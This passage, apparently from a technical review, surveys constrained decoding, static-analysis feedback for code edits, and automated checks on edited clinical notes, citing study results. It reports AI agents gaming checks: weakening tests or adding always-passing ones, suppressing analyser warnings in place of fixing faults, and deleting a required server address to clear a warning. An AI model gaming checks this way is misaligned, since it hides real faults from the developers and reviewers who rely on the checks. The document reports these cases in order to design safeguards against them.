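Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same constraint on the same six models and found that it made the programs worse. They ran each setting ten times at three temperatures (temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens). Unconstrained programs passed significantly more often in all but two settings, where there was no significant difference. At the lowest temperature, Qwen2.5 32B passed 82.3% of the HumanEval problems without the constraint and 72.3% with it.

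They explain this with three sets of programs, which they call languages:

- the model language, which contains the programs that the model is likely to write
- the target language, which contains all valid programs, in this case TypeScript
- the constrained language, which contains the programs that the constraint allows.

A constraint is sound if it allows only valid programs, and complete if it allows all valid programs. Biagiola and colleagues measure alignment as the number of programs in all three sets divided by the number in at least one. The TypeScript constraint is close to sound but far from complete. It doesn't support imports, user-defined types or calls to functions defined later in the file. Without the constraint, Gemma 2 2B wrote 4,231 programs that compiled. The constraint would have rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

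In one problem, the model started to write a call to `isPalindrome` before defining it, which TypeScript allows. The constraint did not recognize the undefined name and blocked it after "is". The model completed the name as `isNaN`, an existing function that checks whether a value is not a number. It then defined a helper function that it never called. The result compiled but was wrong. In other cases, the same kind of block sent the model into a loop until it ran out of time or tokens.

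Biagiola and colleagues also measured the probability the model assigned to its programs. At the lowest temperature, the constrained programs were significantly less probable than the unconstrained ones in 22% of the problems and more probable in only 2%. On problems that Gemma 2 2B solved both with and without the constraint, there was no real difference, so the harm seems to come from cases where the constraint forces a model away from what it would normally write.

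They then trained two of the models to write programs that the constraint accepts. On HumanEval, Qwen2.5 32B's constrained pass rate rose from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. Gemma 2 2B's constrained and unconstrained scores became almost equal, but mainly because the unconstrained score fell from 35.7% to 32.8%. The training problems came from the same collections as the test, so the gains may be smaller on new problems.

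A complete constraint is much easier to build for a simple format. The researchers tested one for TOML, a configuration file format, on 100 tasks. They also tested versions of the grammar that forbade something TOML allows. The table shows how many outputs matched the reference exactly.

| Constraint | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3% | 40.3% | 62.5% |
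| Complete grammar | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No comments | 48.1% | 41.3% | 62.5% |
| No optional spaces | 33.9% | 29.2% | 15.7% |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6% | 39.7% | 1.9% |

The complete grammar helped the weakest model a lot and made no difference to the strongest, which already wrote almost perfect TOML. Forbidding comments did no harm, but when the largest model had to write `port= 80` instead of `port = 80`, it almost never finished a document. Even a trivial rule can stop a model from finishing if it forbids something the model nearly always writes, so a grammar should allow the usual spacing, and a program can do any tidying afterwards.

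Even with a complete grammar enforced, 6.6% of the documents that Qwen2.5 32B wrote were invalid. In 1,000 unconstrained attempts, it wrote 102 invalid documents, 66 of which used the same key twice or had a similar conflict that the grammar doesn't detect.

### Why the two studies disagree

Mündler and colleagues first let the model write freely, then regenerated the program with the constraint only if it didn't compile. Biagiola and colleagues applied the constraint to every program. The table compares the pass rates for writing new functions on HumanEval, using the second study's results at its lowest temperature.

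| Model | Mündler: unconstrained | Mündler: constrained only after a failure | Biagiola: unconstrained | Biagiola: always constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 29.1% | 30.2% | 35.7% | 32.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 41.0% | 43.4% | 50.3% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 68.9% | 71.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 79.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 72.3% |

In the first design, the constraint can't harm a program that already compiles, such as one that calls a function defined later. Regenerating a program that doesn't compile can only help, because that program can't pass its tests. Mündler and colleagues chose this design to imitate a constraint that supports all of TypeScript. Their result is an estimate of what such a constraint might achieve, whereas Biagiola and colleagues measured the existing constraint.

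The first design also gives failed programs a second attempt, which the unconstrained version doesn't get, so some of the gain could come from trying again. A fairer test would compare a constrained second attempt with an unconstrained one.

For code editing, the studies all support letting the model write freely, compiling the result, and trying the constraint only if compilation fails. Existing type constraints still don't work for most large projects because they don't support features such as user-defined classes.

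### Whether a forced format weakens reasoning

Unlike type rules, which are part of what makes a program correct, a JSON wrapper has no bearing on whether the answer to a math problem is right. Requiring such a format can still lower accuracy. Lee and colleagues measured the effects of asking for a format and enforcing it separately, using math, science and logic problems. Across six open-weight models, asking lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. Most newer closed models lost little or no accuracy when the prompt asked for a format.

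The average effect of enforcement is small, but it varies widely between models. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared requesting JSON with enforcing it on 200 grade-school math problems. Enforcement lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 80.5% to 55.2%.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much accuracy a model loses when it must write JSON depends on how much spare capacity it has for the task. On hard competition problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% without JSON to 52.5% with it. Even Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on a harder set, though that was only seven answers out of 133.

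It is hard to predict from this theory how much a particular model's score will drop. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same without JSON, so those scores could not have been used to predict how differently JSON would affect them. Haiku lost points in Fan's tests but none in Lee and colleagues' tests. Fan's prompt required a long record with many fields, and Haiku often ran out of tokens before finishing it, which probably explains much of the disagreement. But running out of tokens can't be the whole explanation, since GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit. Fan also cites a causal analysis that found no effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

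Most of Fan's experiments only requested JSON, so they are better evidence about long output formats than about blocking tokens. In one test directly relevant to editing tools, GPT-4o-mini had to answer by calling a function. It usually wrote only the arguments and skipped the reasoning, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 10%. An editing system that requires an immediate call such as "set duration to 10" may likewise keep the model from first working out what the duration should be.

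The usual remedy is to let the model reason in ordinary text and constrain only what comes after. With Fan's version, Haiku reached 82.0%, compared with 54.3% when it had to reason inside the JSON and 89.0% without JSON. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format. This significantly improved results for 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and worsened them for only two. Letting the model think before giving a single formatted answer improved results for 43 but worsened them for 11. The two-step method roughly doubles the number of tokens. CRANE, a 2025 method that both papers discuss, instead extends the grammar to allow free reasoning.

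If a program does the final formatting, the model can't change the answer at that stage. Ray tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that turned meeting requests into calendar entries. When the model was only asked for JSON, 91.5% of the entries were right, and they stayed right after a program repackaged them. When the decoder enforced the schema, only 48.0% were right. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

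That drop is surprising because every entry was already valid without enforcement, so there should have been little to block. Perhaps the decoder required a particular spacing or order of fields that the later check did not. The TOML results show that such details can do a lot of harm.

These experiments mostly involve math and logic. Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction. Copying "10 days" from a note probably needs little room for reasoning, while working out a new quantity to dispense or finding which clauses depend on a changed definition needs more.

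### Keeping the option to decline

A constraint can also make a model less likely to report that none of the available options is right. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave three small Qwen3 models requests in English and Korean and ten tools, none of which fit. The models could name a tool or answer "None". Restricting them to those eleven answers lowered their accuracy on these requests in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points compared with unrestricted output. When one of the tools did fit, the same restriction made the models better at choosing it.

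Part of the loss came from cutting the answer short. For the smallest model in Korean, stopping the answer after one line lowered the score by 20.0 points, and restricting the tokens then raised it by 19.5. The restriction helped mostly by making answers readable. Compared with the one-line answers, it corrected 698 refusals across all the models, and in 545 of those cases the one-line output had contained no readable answer.

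In an editing system, "None" corresponds to "no change needed" or to the "unclear" value in a template. The system has to allow these answers, and its tests have to include requests for which they are correct. Otherwise, always editing something may make the system look more accurate.

### When to constrain and when to check afterwards

Constraining output makes most sense when the format is short and simple, a program can check it completely, and the model often gets it wrong. Suitable formats include slots with a fixed list of values, JSON records and TOML files. If the model already writes valid output almost every time, constraining it gains little and may steer it into a worse answer, so checking afterwards is better. Checking afterwards is also better when the rules are incomplete or can't be applied until the whole file is written.

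Custom constraints need access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial services usually don't provide in full. Some services can enforce a JSON schema themselves, but a rule about TypeScript types can only be checked there after the output is finished.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* recommends testing with the exact model, schema, software version and prompt that the system will use. For edits, such a test should count right, silently wrong and invalid outputs separately, because a single validity score hides the increase in silent errors. The decision then depends on what each error costs. In the earlier example, blocking removes 60 visible failures per 100 outputs but adds 22.5 silent errors. If a person handles each visible failure, blocking is cheaper only if

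22.5 × cost of a silent error < 60 × cost of a visible failure,

which means that a silent error must cost less than about 2.7 times as much as a visible one. That might be true of labels in a photo archive. It is very unlikely to be true of a prescription, where a visible failure costs a pharmacist a minute and a silent one may reach the patient.

A system that has to constrain its output can still recover some of the lost warning by recording how much probability the blocking removed. In Lee's experiment with the tools, this amount had no relation to the harm until it reached about 48% (interval 32–52%), after which the harm rose steeply. The threshold may differ for other models and tasks, but an edit is a good candidate for human review if the program had to block most of the model's probability while writing it.

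## Checking code edits with static analysis

After a model finishes writing code, static analysis can check the whole result for faults without running it. Unlike the type constraints in the previous section, this check works with any model and uses the programming language's ordinary tools.

### Comparing warnings before and after an edit

Most files already produce warnings, so the check has to separate the faults that an edit introduced from those that were already there. A wrapper can do this in six steps:

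1. Run the tools on the original files and save the warnings.
2. Apply the edit to a copy.
3. Run the same tools on the copy.
4. Compare the two lists and keep only the new warnings.
5. Return the new warnings to the model with the lines they refer to, and let it try again, up to a fixed number of attempts.
6. If no new warnings remain, replace the original with the copy. If the attempts run out, discard the copy and tell the user.

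Four kinds of tool are useful here:

| Tool | What it checks | A fault it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Whether the code follows the grammar of the language | A missing bracket |
| Type checker | Whether each value is of the kind the code needs | A number where a function expects text |
| Linter | Common mistakes and breaches of style | A variable that no line defines |
| Security analyser | Patterns that attackers often exploit | A database query built from a user's input |

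The parser should run first, since the other tools can do little with a file that doesn't parse. The type checker should also check the files that depend on the edited one. If a model renames a function but misses one of the calls to it, the error appears in the calling file. Checking dependent files is one of the few ways to detect a missed target without knowing what the user asked for.

Line numbers are unreliable for matching warnings from before and after an edit, because adding one line shifts every line below it. *LintEval* (Deng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats two warnings as the same if they come from the same rule and have the same text. A program that does this should also count the matching warnings. If a file had one "line too long" warning before the edit and has two afterward, the edit added one.

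Sending the model the old warnings too encourages over-editing. LintEval contains 13,061 working programs in C++, Python and Java, averaging 61 lines and 13 warnings each. Deng and colleagues asked models to clear the warnings without changing what the programs do. Only 68.3% of GPT-5.4-mini's versions still passed their tests. In those, it had removed a net 90.4% of the warnings and added or deleted 60 lines on average. A replaced line counts twice, so this equals rewriting about half the program. Fixing tools that use no language model also broke programs; 76.3% still passed.

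### One edit, two attempts

In this invented example, a Python function adds up the prices in a file of orders:

```python
def total(path):
    orders = json.load(open(path))
    return sum(o["price"] for o in orders)
```

The user wants it to leave out cancelled orders. Pylint, a common Python linter, already has several warnings for this file, including one for the missing description of the function and one for opening a file without stating its text encoding. The wrapper saves them. The model then changes the last line:

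```python
    return sum(o["price"] for o in orders if order["status"] != "cancelled")
```

The old warnings are still there, along with a new one:

```
Undefined variable 'order' (undefined-variable)
```

The wrapper returns only this warning and the line it refers to. On the second attempt the model writes:

```python
    return sum(o["price"] for o in orders if o["status"] != "cancelled")
```

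This version produces no new warnings, so the wrapper replaces the original file with it. The function still doesn't specify an encoding, which is correct because nobody asked for that change.

### What coding agents do with the warnings

*SWE-agent* (2024), an early coding agent, included a small static-analysis check in its edit command. The model gave a range of lines and the replacement text, and a linter checked the result. If the edit introduced a serious error, such as a syntax error, the command discarded the edit, showed the model the error and prompted it to try again.

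With this command, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 18.0% of 300 bugs from real Python projects. It fixed 15.0% when the command had no linter and 10.3% when it had to edit through ordinary shell commands. It therefore fixed nine more bugs with the linter than without it, a difference small enough that some of it may be due to chance.

On a larger set of 2,294 tasks, 51.7% of runs included at least one failed edit. The model's chance of eventually making a successful edit was 90.5% at the outset but 57.2% after one failure. Part of that drop is probably because harder edits are more likely to fail, but it's still a reason to limit retries.

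Some newer agents show the model static analysis warnings and let it decide what to do next. *openJiuwen* (2026) uses a language server, the kind of program that underlines errors in a code editor. After a relevant change, the system ranks the warnings, removes duplicates and limits how many the model sees, per file and in total.

Showing warnings has an advantage over refusing edits when a change covers several files. If a model renames a function in one file, calls to the old name in other files are errors until the model updates them, so a strict check would block the rename. A reasonable compromise is to reject edits with syntax errors immediately but run the type checker only after all the edits are done.

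*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent built at Meta that repairs code after a test fails. On 123 real failures, the agent solved 28.5% without feedback and 42.3% with results from static analysis and tests, over an average of 11.8 rounds. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from static analysis.

In live use, a patch reached an engineer only after passing the static checks, the tests, and then a language model trained to reject poor fixes. Even so, engineers accepted only 31.5% of the fixes they reviewed over three months. Some of the rest may have been correct but unwanted, and engineers described some as partly right and a good starting point.

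### Ten rounds of feedback

Blyth, Licorish and colleagues (2025), in *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop*, tested repeated feedback with GPT-4o on 470 security-sensitive Python tasks. They used Pylint to check general quality and Bandit to check security. In each round, a program inserted warnings into the code next to the lines they referred to and asked GPT-4o for a corrected version. The program kept the new version if it scored at least as well as the old one. Passing the tests counted more than anything else in the score. Each security warning lowered the score by 10 to 30 points, and each warning of any other kind lowered it by 3.

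The table shows the share of programs with each kind of issue when GPT-4o received up to five warnings per round for up to ten rounds.

| Kind of issue | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Security | 44.6% | 14.9% |
| Readability | 85.8% | 11.4% |
| Reliability | 57.1% | 13.1% |
| Maintainability | 13.1% | 1.3% |
| Errors | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The abstract gives slightly better figures for security and reliability because it combines the best results from different settings. Sending one warning at a time worked worst. After ten rounds, 32.6% of the programs handled this way still had readability issues, since many had started with more than ten warnings.

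Errors fell much less than readability issues. One of the most common remaining messages was "unable to import", which may just mean that the machine running the check lacks a library. Editing the code can't properly fix that, so the tools should run in the same environment as the program.

Many programs stopped improving after the third or fourth round, and some proposed versions were worse than the ones they replaced. About 5% of rounds introduced a security issue.

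The share of programs that passed their tests rose from 37.2% to 47.5%, but this gain may not come from the warnings. When a program failed a test, GPT-4o also received the test's error message. There was also no comparison group in which it revised its code without warnings. Bandit both supplied the security feedback and measured the result, so any change that stopped its warning counted as an improvement.

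An example in the paper shows why that is a problem. GPT-4o had written a function that counts the rows in a database table:

```python
query = f"SELECT COUNT(*) FROM {table_name}"
cursor.execute(query)
```

The warning read:

```
Possible SQL injection vector through string-based query construction.
```

It means that someone who controls `table_name` could slip their own commands into the query. GPT-4o's second attempt was:

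```python
cursor.execute("SELECT COUNT(*) FROM ?", (table_name,))
```

A question mark is the standard protection when the input is a value, such as a customer's name. But SQLite, the database in this example, doesn't accept one in place of a table name, so the query now fails every time. The function catches the error, prints a message and returns no count. Blyth and colleagues still describe the problem as resolved.

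A working repair would first check that `table_name` is one of the tables in the database and then build the query as before. Bandit would probably give the same warning, because the code still builds the query from text. A loop that only counts warnings would therefore rank the broken version above the correct one.

### Interrupting the model at a warning

Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, avoided this circularity by measuring security with tests, real attacks or a language model judge, depending on the benchmark. They also gave the feedback earlier. Their wrapper runs Semgrep, a security analyser, each time the model completes a line, if the code so far parses. When Semgrep gives a warning, the wrapper stops the model, deletes the flagged line and everything after it, shows the model the warning, and has it continue from there.

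They tried two ways of passing the warning to the model. In the first, called Comment, the model describes each block of code in a comment before writing it. The wrapper goes back to the last of these comments and adds another with the quoted warning and a statement that the model will avoid the issue. In the second, called Steering, the wrapper adds the warning to the end of the user's message, along with a recommended fix and an instruction to apply the fix only if it doesn't conflict with the task. If the same warning appears again, the model starts over from the beginning.

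The models wrote new programs, so the results apply only indirectly to edits. These are DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's results on RiskyPy, a set of 73 tasks chosen because analysers tend to flag the solutions:

| Feedback | Works and is secure | Works | Output tokens, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 96.3% | 1.0 |
| Comment | 45.7% | 81.3% | 1.9 |
| Steering | 64.4% | 82.2% | 1.7 |
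| Bandit's report after writing, with several candidate repairs | 66.2% | 77.6% | 9.8 |
| The model's own criticism, with no analyser | 63.5% | 89.5% | 18.3 |

Steering produced more programs that were both working and secure, but it also broke many that had worked. Having the model criticise its own code, without an analyser, worked almost as well but used about eleven times as many tokens as Steering. Although Steering used few tokens, it took 9.6 times as long as generating code without feedback, because it ran Semgrep after every line. For an edit of a few lines, running Semgrep once at the end would avoid most of that delay.

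The other two models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Qwen2.5-72B, didn't improve significantly on any of the three benchmarks. The effect also depended on the rule. In the next table, "solved" means a working but insecure program became secure and still worked, and "broke" means a working program stopped working. The percentages are of the cases in which the rule interrupted the model.

| What the rule warns about | What a fix requires | DeepSeek: solved / broke | Qwen2.5-72B: solved / broke |
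|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe XML parser | Replacing the parser | 30.3% / 2.0% | 9.1% / 6.1% |
| Running text as code with `eval` | Usually restructuring | 63.6% / 0% | 3.2% / 36.5% |
| Passing a command to the system shell | Usually restructuring | 8.9% / 11.1% | 2.1% / 6.2% |
| A server open to outside connections | Nothing, because the task requires it | 0% / 23.1% | 0% / 15.9% |

Lunghi and colleagues conclude that rules with a local fix benefit most. Replacing the XML parser, a local fix, was the only change that helped more than one model. But DeepSeek's largest gain was on `eval`, where the fix usually isn't local, so their conclusion applies mainly to weaker models.

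### Warnings that contradict the task

Semgrep's rule about outside connections did only harm. It warns against listening on the address 0.0.0.0, but the tasks where it came up, from the BaxBench benchmark, require this because other machines must be able to reach the server. In 83 cases, the rule was triggered on a task where the model's program had worked without feedback. In 79 of them, the model removed the required address, although it had been instructed in the prompt to put the task first.

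A server changed in this way can look more secure. With Steering, the share of DeepSeek's applications that attackers broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%. But the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%, largely because neither users nor attackers could reach the applications. The share that both worked and resisted attack fell by ten percentage points.

Models don't act on every warning. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of cases where the warning was about fetching a URL supplied at runtime. But telling a model to ignore unsuitable warnings isn't reliable enough, so whoever sets up the system should switch off rules that conflict with how the software has to run. Lunghi and colleagues also suggest requiring the model either to fix a problem or to justify the code against the specification, but they haven't tested this.

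Editing has an advantage over writing new code here, because if the original server listens on 0.0.0.0, the warning is in the saved list and never reaches the model. The danger remains when an edit adds such a line.

False alarms are common even where no rule contradicts the task. On RiskyPy, the judge considered 39–52% of the flagged working programs secure. These figures are rough, since two human experts agreed with each other on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs.

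Analysers also miss many insecure programs. On SecEvalPlus, another of the benchmarks, 62–87% of the working programs failed at least one security test, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of those. An edit with no new security warnings may therefore still be insecure.

The choice of measure also changes how successful the feedback looks. On RiskyPy, the share of working programs with no warnings rose significantly in all 12 comparisons between analyser-guided methods and no feedback, but the share of programs that worked and that the judge rated secure rose significantly in only two. The drop in security issues that Blyth and colleagues reported, from 44.6% to 14.9%, probably overstates the real improvement for the same reason.

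### Clearing a warning without fixing the cause

Most analysers let programmers hide a warning that they consider wrong. In Java code checked with SonarQube, for example, the comment `//NOSONAR` hides every warning on its line. A model that has to reach zero warnings can use the same comment to hide a real fault.

*CodeCureAgent* (2025) uses an agent that first decides whether a warning is justified, then repairs the code if it is or suppresses the warning if it isn't. The agent is prompted to prefer suppressing a single line, because suppressing warnings for a whole class could hide other problems, including some in code added later.

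Suppressions can accumulate even when most of them are justified. *AgenticTyper* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add type checking to two old JavaScript projects with 81,000 lines in total. It dealt with all 633 type errors in 20 minutes for $25, but left 409 suppressions in the code. The paper classes 383 of them as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, a faulty value caused errors in several places, and the agent suppressed those errors instead of fixing the value at its source.

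AgenticTyper could at least confirm that the programs still behaved the same, by comparing the compiled JavaScript from before and after its edits. The same check suits any edit that should affect only types or comments.

The simplest protection is for the wrapper to treat a new suppression comment as a new warning and require a person to approve it. The linter's settings should also be outside the edit scope, since switching off a rule clears all its warnings at once.

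### What tests add

Static analysis has no information about what a program is supposed to do. If the file in the orders example spells the status "canceled", with one l, the edited function excludes no orders, and no tool reports an error because both spellings are valid text.

Counting warnings doesn't reveal such errors, even across many programs. In LintEval, GPT-5.4-mini removed a net 89.2% of the warnings from the programs it broke and 90.4% from the programs that still worked.

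A test runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Suppose a file in the usual format contains a normal order for 20 and a cancelled one for 30. The total should be 20, but the edited function returns 50, so the test fails.

Each edit needs a test of the requested change, which should fail on the original file and pass on the edited one, and tests of everything else, which should pass on both. The wrapper should run all of these tests on the original first, preferably several times, because some tests are broken or give different results between runs. *SAFEdit* (2026), which evaluated a multi-agent system on the EDIT-Bench collection of code edits, excluded 40 of 485 tasks because of faults like these or missing software.

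Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur (2026), in *Edit, But Verify*, examined the tests in two collections, EDIT-Bench and CanItEdit. EDIT-Bench has 108 distinct problems based on developers' real requests. A typical problem has four tests, which run only 40% of the statements in the file. Among the 39 problems whose tests ran less than three quarters of the edited lines, 59% of the test suites would not detect unrequested changes elsewhere. The 59% is an estimate because a language model helped classify the test suites.

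One EDIT-Bench problem involves adding Dropout, a layer that randomly switches off parts of a neural network during training. The tests count the Dropout layers, so a model that adds them correctly but also changes the size of the network's filters passes every test, although it has damaged protected content. Zhu and colleagues' experiments showed that tests also accept repairs much larger than necessary.

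Tests can reject correct edits too. One EDIT-Bench test expects 1² + 1² + 1² + 2² to equal 5, when the answer is 7, so seven models failed it with correct edits. Another test requires a particular piece of text in the source code and rejects a recommended way of doing the same job. All 40 models failed the same 15 problems, and Ebrahimi and Rajbahadur attribute 11 of these to faults in the benchmark.

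An average pass rate can hide both wrong passes and wrong failures. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark for writing code, reports that 170 of 1,890 verdicts (9%) changed after its tasks and tests were reviewed and corrected. The overall pass rate hardly moved, because 83 programs went from passing to failing and 87 from failing to passing.

An agent that can edit the tests can also make them easier. *TensorBench* (2026) used two language models to check 1,393 agent runs for weakened tests, new tests that pass whatever the code does, and changes that do nothing. These were a particular problem with Qwen3 and Gemini 3.1, so the paper treats their pass rates of 22.1% and 31.7% as loose upper limits. To prevent this, the wrapper should run its own copy of the existing tests, which the agent can't change. Tests that the agent adds can be useful, but the wrapper shouldn't use them to decide whether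 to accept the edit.

Planting faults in correct code shows which ones a set of tests detects, and is worth doing before relying on the tests. CodeAssay planted 4,008 small faults, and its tests, which are hidden from models, detected 74.8% of them. Some of the undetected faults may not have changed what the program does. For an editing system, the planted faults should include changes outside the requested region, like the unrelated changes that Wu and Wu used to test their checker.

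## Checking edits to clinical text

An automatic check has to compare an edited clinical note with general medical rules, the patient's record, or the order that led to the edit, because a note can't be tested by running it, as code can.

### Six checks and what they need

| Check | Example of an error it catches | What the program needs |
|---|---|---|
| Dose range | Metformin 1,000 mg twice daily for a patient with severe kidney disease | A drug catalog and the patient's age, weight and latest kidney results |
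| Allergies and other medicines | Amoxicillin for a patient who is allergic to penicillin | Complete lists of allergies and medicines |
| Numbers and units | "0.5 mg" becomes "5 mg" | The source text |
| Negation | "No fever" becomes "fever" | The source text |
| Body side | "Left kidney" becomes "right kidney" | The source text |
| Required items | The note no longer tells the patient to stop a medicine | A list of what the note must contain |

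The first two checks apply fixed medical rules. The metformin dose in the table is ordinary for an adult with healthy kidneys, so the rule works only if the program has a recent kidney test result. Without one, the program should report that it couldn't check the dose instead of letting the edit pass.

Models do make the kinds of error in the other four rows. In *Automated generation of discharge summaries*, a model got the patient's age wrong in a third of 25 summaries. A program could prevent this error by calculating the age itself. *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models* looked at summaries of reports on removing blood clots after a stroke. In those summaries, 44.7% of the hallucinations (statements the source doesn't support) named a vessel on the wrong side.

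Wael Salloum, a cofounder of a medical AI company, told MDedge about summaries that read "no known drug allergies" for patients who had drug allergies. An allergy check that relied on such a summary would find no conflict with any medicine. The check should therefore take allergies from the original record, never from the edited text.

*Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* describes a case in which a doctor had replaced atenolol with metoprolol and told the patient to stop taking atenolol. One model left out all the medicines, and another mentioned metoprolol but not the instruction to stop atenolol. A patient who followed the second version might take both drugs, which are of the same type. A list of required medicine names would miss this error if atenolol appeared elsewhere in the text, so the list needs to include the action for each medicine (start,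 stop or change).

As with the contracts for office files, the edit must contain the requested change, and every other fact must match the source. The program must check each number together with what it measures. If it only looked for the number somewhere in the source, it would accept a wrong 14-day course because the source mentions 14 tablets.

When a model rewrites a note in plain language for a patient, every fact has to match the source. But extracting the facts is harder, because the wording can change completely while the meaning stays the same. "No evidence of pneumonia" and "we found no sign of a lung infection" share few words, and a parser built for medication entries can't match them.

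*DOSSIER* (Zhang, Nagesh and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn a claim, such as that the patient took blood thinners in the past 12 hours, into a database query. The database supplies the answer, so the model can't invent an entry in the record, though it may still write the wrong query.

### Why 14 days passes almost every check

In the medication list from earlier, the doctor changes the amoxicillin course from 7 days to 10, but the model writes 14. Suppose the patient is an adult with healthy kidneys and no allergies, and the hospital's rule allows amoxicillin courses of 3 to 14 days.

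| Check | What the program finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily dose | 1,000 mg, within the adult range | Pass |
| Duration range | 14 days, within the limit | Pass |
| Allergies and other medicines | No conflict | Pass |
| Required items | Three medicines, each with a dose and frequency | Pass |
| Protected content, compared with the old list | Only the duration in entry 1 has changed | Pass |
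| Duration, compared with the order | 14 days instead of 10 | Fail |

A narrower range wouldn't solve the problem, because 14 days is right for some patients. Comparing the duration with the old list wouldn't help either, because the correct edit also differs from that list.

Searching the patient's whole record could give the wrong answer. If nobody has filed the new order yet, the record still shows 7 days, and the correct value of 10 days looks unsupported. If the patient took amoxicillin for 14 days last year, an incorrect value of 14 days looks supported. The program has to compare the duration with this particular order.

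Retries, like blocking invalid output, can replace an obvious error with one that is hard to notice. If the program rejects 100 days and asks for a value between 3 and 14, the model might write 14. The program should tell the model to reread the order, without suggesting a range.

In *A 75-Word Limit Shouldn't Take Five Tries*, Arvan describes how retries fix only what a program checks. A model answered patients' questions from their records, with instructions to stay under 75 words and use plain language. In the test, 64.3% of answers met the length and format rules on the first attempt, and all did within five. Nothing checked the reading level, and the answers remained about three school grades harder to read than clinicians' answers.

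### How often models get clinical text wrong

Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of these summaries. Some of this spread arises because researchers count different things. A summary with one bad sentence in 20 has an error rate of 5% by sentence and 100% by summary. The rates don't show how dangerous the errors are. The checklist cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients.

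In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) graded how dangerous a model's errors were. They had GPT-4 write 450 notes from transcripts of medical consultations, using 18 setups. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript on the CREOLA review platform, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

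| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Affected sentences | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination is more likely than an omission to be major. But omissions were so much more common that they made up 77% of all major errors (286 of 370). A check that only looks for false statements in a note would therefore miss most major errors.

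About 30% of the hallucinations were negations of something true. These mostly appeared in the note's plan for the patient's care.

Changes to the prompt greatly affected the number of errors. One version included instructions for GPT-4 to include all important negations, keep quantities and write "unknown" where the transcript had no answer. Compared with an earlier prompt, it reduced major omissions in 25 notes from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Having the model list the facts before writing the note increased errors, to 47 major omissions and 25 major hallucinations.

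All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the first prompts they tested. They refined the prompts on the same small set of consultations they used for scoring, so the best results may not hold for new patients. GPT-4 was also writing new notes, not editing existing ones.

Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, had six models rewrite the conclusions of 300 radiology reports in plain language. They then changed words in the reports, for example from "mild" to "severe", and had the models rewrite them again. GPT-5 checked whether each new version reflected the change. The table shows how often it found no sign of the change.

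| Type of word changed | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty, such as "no evidence of" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "mild" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
| Disease or abnormality | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The models usually kept the name of the disease but often lost where it was, how severe it was or how sure the radiologist was. A required-items check that only looks for the disease would pass these rewrites. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* reports an example of this error in practice, where a summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when the record had "moderate".

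The percentages in the table may be too high, because GPT-5 could have missed changes that the rewrites contained. Some of the substitutions were also medically implausible.

GPT-5 also checked for unsupported additions and found them in 18–30% of the rewrites GPT-5-mini made with a short prompt, depending on how the researchers had changed the report. Two radiologists then read 105 rewrites made with the same model and prompt. At least two of the three assessors (the radiologists and GPT-5) found an addition in 66 of these (63%). GPT-5 therefore probably missed many additions, unless they were unusually common in the 105 rewrites.

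Those 66 rewrites contained 100 additions, of which 45 were unsupported recommendations for follow-up and only two were invented diseases. The study didn't grade how harmful the additions were. Follow-up advice is a good target for a simple check because a program can flag any recommendation in the rewrite that has no counterpart in the report.

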